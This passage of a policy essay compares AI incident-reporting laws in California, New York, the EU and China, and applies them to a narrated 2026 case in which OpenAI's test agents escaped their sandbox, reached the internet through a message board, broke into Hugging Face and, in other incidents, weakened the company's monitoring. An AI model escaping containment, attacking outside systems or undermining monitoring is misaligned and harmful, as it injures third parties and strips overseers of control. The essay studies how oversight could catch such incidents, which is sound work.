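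METR has called for independent investigation of incidents like these. An investigator with access to all 80 cases could establish which ones affected outsiders, when staff understood what had happened and when they told the victims. How much an investigator could learn would depend on the terms of the investigation. OpenAI kept its own handling of the Hugging Face attack out of METR's earlier investigation, whereas the Columbia board could question NASA's managers and read their emails. An investigation with that kind of access could explain why OpenAI took 29 days to send Services Australia a five-paragraph message.

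## Laws and proposals that send incident reports outside the company

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by a particular date. California and the European Union already set deadlines for telling a public body about the most serious AI incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The deadlines are fairly short, from one to 15 days, but they start only once a developer has noticed the incident, and most of the incidents they cover are ones that have already caused serious harm. They would have helped little in the Hugging Face case, because most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what its staff had seen.

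### What the laws require

California's Act, known by its bill number, SB 53, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gets at a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without permission, and death or injury results.
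- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

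The developer has 15 days from "discovering" such an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. In an analysis of the bill prepared for the California Legislature, the 15 days run from the incident itself. That would be much stricter, because a developer that took 16 days to notice an incident would already have missed the deadline.

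The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four triggers almost word for word but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

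Both states' laws cover models that a company uses only internally. Neither law's definition of an incident requires the model to have been released, and the report must state whether internal use was involved. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

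The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies that follow the code comply with the Act. Other companies must demonstrate compliance another way. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks before the European Commission was due to start enforcing them.

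In the copy of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that its model was responsible is enough for a report. The first report can leave gaps if the company says what it does not yet know. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* notes that the Commission has also published a standard form.

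| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
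| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Covered | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems broad enough to include a model still in testing, but much of the monitoring that would reveal such incidents applies to models already on the market.

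China's deadlines are much shorter, but they are for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The national measures that set them took effect on 1 November 2025. For the more serious grades of incident, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace authority. The measures grade incidents by the damage to networks and data, and have no separate trigger for AI. They would cover a model used only inside a company if it caused such damage, but not if it had merely deceived its developer.

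The two American Acts and the code's reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the victim. If OpenAI had promptly reported the Medicare portal incident in California, Services Australia would have heard about it only if a state official had decided to pass the report on.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) up to $1 million for failing to report, which is about what OpenAI was spending every two days to search its old logs. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither state's fines for failing to do so apply to them.

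### Protection for employees who report

Employees often know about a problem before the company officially discovers it. SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

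The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it in good faith must get a monthly update on the investigation. The company's officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing, must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. In the 1960s, Downs recommended this kind of route around the middle levels. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that reporting contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

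Two OpenAI employees reportedly emailed executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. Such a general complaint might not show a specific and substantial danger. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so employees who thought the company was neglecting monitoring it had promised could report a breach without having to prove danger. The monthly updates would also have made it harder for executives to reply once and then drop the matter.

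The protection has gaps. The on-call staff who investigated the June alert would probably qualify, but the team that saw the message board in May might not, if its members were researchers with no responsibility for incidents. The definition of a protected employee also does not mention contractors. Employees outside the definition can still report violations of the Act under California's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no equivalent section, and the EU code lists a policy against retaliation only as one example of what a healthy risk culture looks like.

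SB 53 also does not require any individual employee to speak up. It helps someone who is worried and afraid of the consequences of speaking up, but the May team may not have been worried.

### The deadlines and the Hugging Face dates

The table shows when a first report on the attack on Hugging Face would have been due if all these rules had been in force throughout 2026 and the attack had met their definitions. The due date depends on which event starts the reporting period. The EU column uses the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

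| Event that starts the clock | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders find agents exchanging messages and moving through the network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI and Hugging Face match their evidence | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

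OpenAI understood on 20 July that its agents had attacked another company, so that is the natural date of discovery. It told the public the next day, two days before New York's deadline and two weeks before California's. A company could have complied with all of these laws without reporting anything until a week after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems.

A shorter deadline makes surprisingly little difference to the whole. From the May observation to the latest permitted report would have taken

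55 + 15 = 70 days

in California and

55 + 3 = 58 days

in New York. Cutting the deadline by 80 per cent shortens the total by only 17 per cent, because the 55 days before recognition stay the same. Starting California's clock on 27 June instead of 20 July would bring the report forward by 23 days, almost twice as much as adopting New York's deadline.

The May observation probably does not count as discovery under any of these rules. The team saw agents break the limits of a test, but nobody had died or been injured, so in California and New York only the deception trigger could apply. The agents had got round OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they had deceived the company, or that a few notes on a message board showed a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's Act also doesn't say whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so a company could argue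 that it had discovered nothing until the news reached someone responsible for incidents. The EU code could have required a report of a serious breach, but an agent reaching the internet with no known victim looks more like a near miss.

The June alert is a stronger candidate for reporting, particularly under New York's wording. A developer there can't delay the reporting deadline by misreading facts it already has, and the responders had most of the important facts on 27 June. A report by 30 June would have reached the state 11 days before the break-in began. But a careful lawyer could still have advised against reporting, on the ground that the agents were practising hacking in a hacking test. I expect many companies would take that advice.

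Even the attack is a doubtful case, because it injured nobody and caused no known losses near $1 billion. The two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened its monitoring, come closer to meeting the deception trigger.

A law would have to require reports of near misses to cover what the team saw in May. Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework did so as of April 2026. A rule could require a report whenever a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it, even if it does no harm. New York's 72-hour deadline would then have fallen on 29 May, 43 days before the break-in. The team would still have had to realise that it had seen something reportable and tell whoever files the reports, so the rule would rely on the same internal route that failed. But it would give a company a strong reason to tell every team what to look for.

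Early evidence can also disappear. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the Commission wants companies to keep records continuously because signs of a coming incident are easily lost or overwritten before anyone notices the incident. OpenAI's repair of 6 July wiped the agents' message board from the live service.

### What a public recipient can add

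In aviation, a crash showed the value of sending incident reports to a shared recipient. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential system for reporting such near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them.

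AI developers were in a similar position in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations from April and Google's did so in May. An agency that heard about both could have told other developers to check their test environments before July, but only if the two companies had noticed in time, and it isn't clear when either did.

An agency might also have connected the evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face held separately. If OpenAI had reported in early July that someone had taken over a service used by its test agents, and on 16 July Hugging Face had reported an attack by autonomous agents, an analyst who read both reports could have suspected a link that day. That was four days before the companies found the link and three days before the agents read OpenAI's stored passwords.

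Cybersecurity law seeks the same benefit. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a bill that would require regulated organisations to send a brief notice to their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The government wants the information so that its experts can support the victims and help other organisations strengthen their defences. Reporting in two stages also addresses OpenAI's argument in Sydney for waiting, because nobody expects the first notice to be complete.

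Whoever receives incident reports has to look for patterns deliberately. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, which require a company to assess related computer incidents together if they have the same root cause. SB 53 has no such provision. Reports from developers also won't reveal every pattern. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered one set of Russian influence operations that used AI, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data from every developer would not have revealed it.

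### Another layer, cautious lawyers and too many reports

A public body can become another stage at which a report is delayed. China's disease reporting system could carry a case to Beijing within hours, but officials still held cases back. Australia's security staff took nine days to pass OpenAI's email to the national coordinator. In California, reports go to an office that handles emergencies in general, and its staff may take longer to recognise the significance of an agent writing to a message board than that of an earthquake. New York's new office has only this Act to administer, and large developers will pay for it. They must also give the office the names of three people it can contact, which is a sensible precaution given that a warning in Australia sat in an inbox for a day and a half.

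Even if officials read an incident report carefully, they may not warn other companies. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and each state's officials may share them with other parts of government but don't have to. The public will get only anonymous totals once a year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first annual report as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. An incident that California reviewed in January 2027 might not be included in a public report until January 2028, so the annual reports can't serve as warnings.

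Companies may also report defensively, telling the authorities as little as the law allows. California's attorney general both enforces the Act and can pass incident reports on, so a developer's lawyers have much the same reason for caution as with a public disclosure. Confidentiality helps a little, since competitors and journalists won't see the report. Aviation goes further by separating the people who learn from mistakes from those who punish them. International aviation rules also require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. A similar system for AI could protect prompt and honest reports of near misses while still penalising concealment and serious harm.

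The number of reports depends on where the law sets the threshold. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, a figure based on OpenAI's admission to California, the recipient would get about eight reports a week, which a small expert staff could read properly. If each developer instead forwarded 1,000 raw alerts a year, as in the earlier example, the staff would get about 96 a week, of which only about one would be real. A near-miss rule should therefore cover confirmed cases in which a model got past a barrier, and leave unconfirmed alerts with the company.

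### Proposals for quicker help

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing a frontier system, a company write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm. The company would have to notify a government agency at once, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the system to find the cause, and require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

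If OpenAI had claimed in such a document that agents under test could not reach the internet, the May observation would have contradicted it. The team would not have needed to predict an attack or judge how bad one might be to see that the claim was wrong. But Ortega's proposal covers only systems that a company has released to the public, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. He notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and after the events of 2026 that extension looks essential.

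Coordinated containment would be most useful when an incident spreads from one company to another. In July an agency could have contacted every company whose systems OpenAI's agents had used, including those OpenAI had no relationship with. Ortega defends his design by comparing it with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where the worst accidents could also kill thousands of people. But similar stakes don't show that the same procedures will work, and Fukushima illustrates the danger of officials directing technical work they can't see. The developer should stop its own agents without waiting for the agency to reply, but the agency should be able to order other measures.

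Gomez and colleagues address which incidents need an international response. Their criteria require immediate escalation if a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, its weights leak, or its developer loses control, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Other incidents qualify if the harm is severe and crosses borders, and near misses can produce a lower-level alert. Applied to ten incidents, the criteria gave these results:

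| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a network of websites seeding AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's failure to alert the police before a school shooting |

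The criteria worked best on sudden events with an identifiable cause. Two of the five cases in the top group, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, depended heavily on judgement. They qualified only when the assessors combined many small harms, and neither reached the required severity in any single category on the numerical scale. The researchers tested their own criteria on only ten incidents, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

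These criteria excluded the school shooting because AI had not caused it and was only a possible means of detecting it. That is reasonable for a system concerned with international emergencies, but a country then needs a separate rule for reporting dangerous users, since neither the criteria nor SB 53 would have led the company to report the banned account to the police. The Hugging Face attack, which came after the tests, looks like a clear case of lost control and should have qualified for immediate escalation once someone recognised it.

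Chatham House, a policy institute in London, proposed in 2026 that AI security institutes should have mandates for crises. These institutes already have staff who understand the models, which a general emergency office may lack. A mandate would need to specify in advance whether an institute can give orders during an incident or only advise. Otherwise, companies could lose time working out whose instructions to follow.

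Others have proposed a single centralised project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work, with a priority channel for urgent messages. Warnings sent through this channel could avoid the repeated handovers that weakened the Columbia engineers' doubts. The channel would soon fill up if every team could mark its own requests as urgent, so someone would have to check how people used it, without the power to block messages before they were delivered. The project would also need someone outside it to receive warnings, since staff whose leaders ignored them could not turn to a competitor or an independent regulator.

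Incidents can also cross between rival states. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned a further exchange by November. It is unclear from the announcement how quickly either side would use the channel in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company had noticed and told someone in government. California's rule would give the company up to 15 days to report the incident after noticing it, unless lives were in imminent danger.
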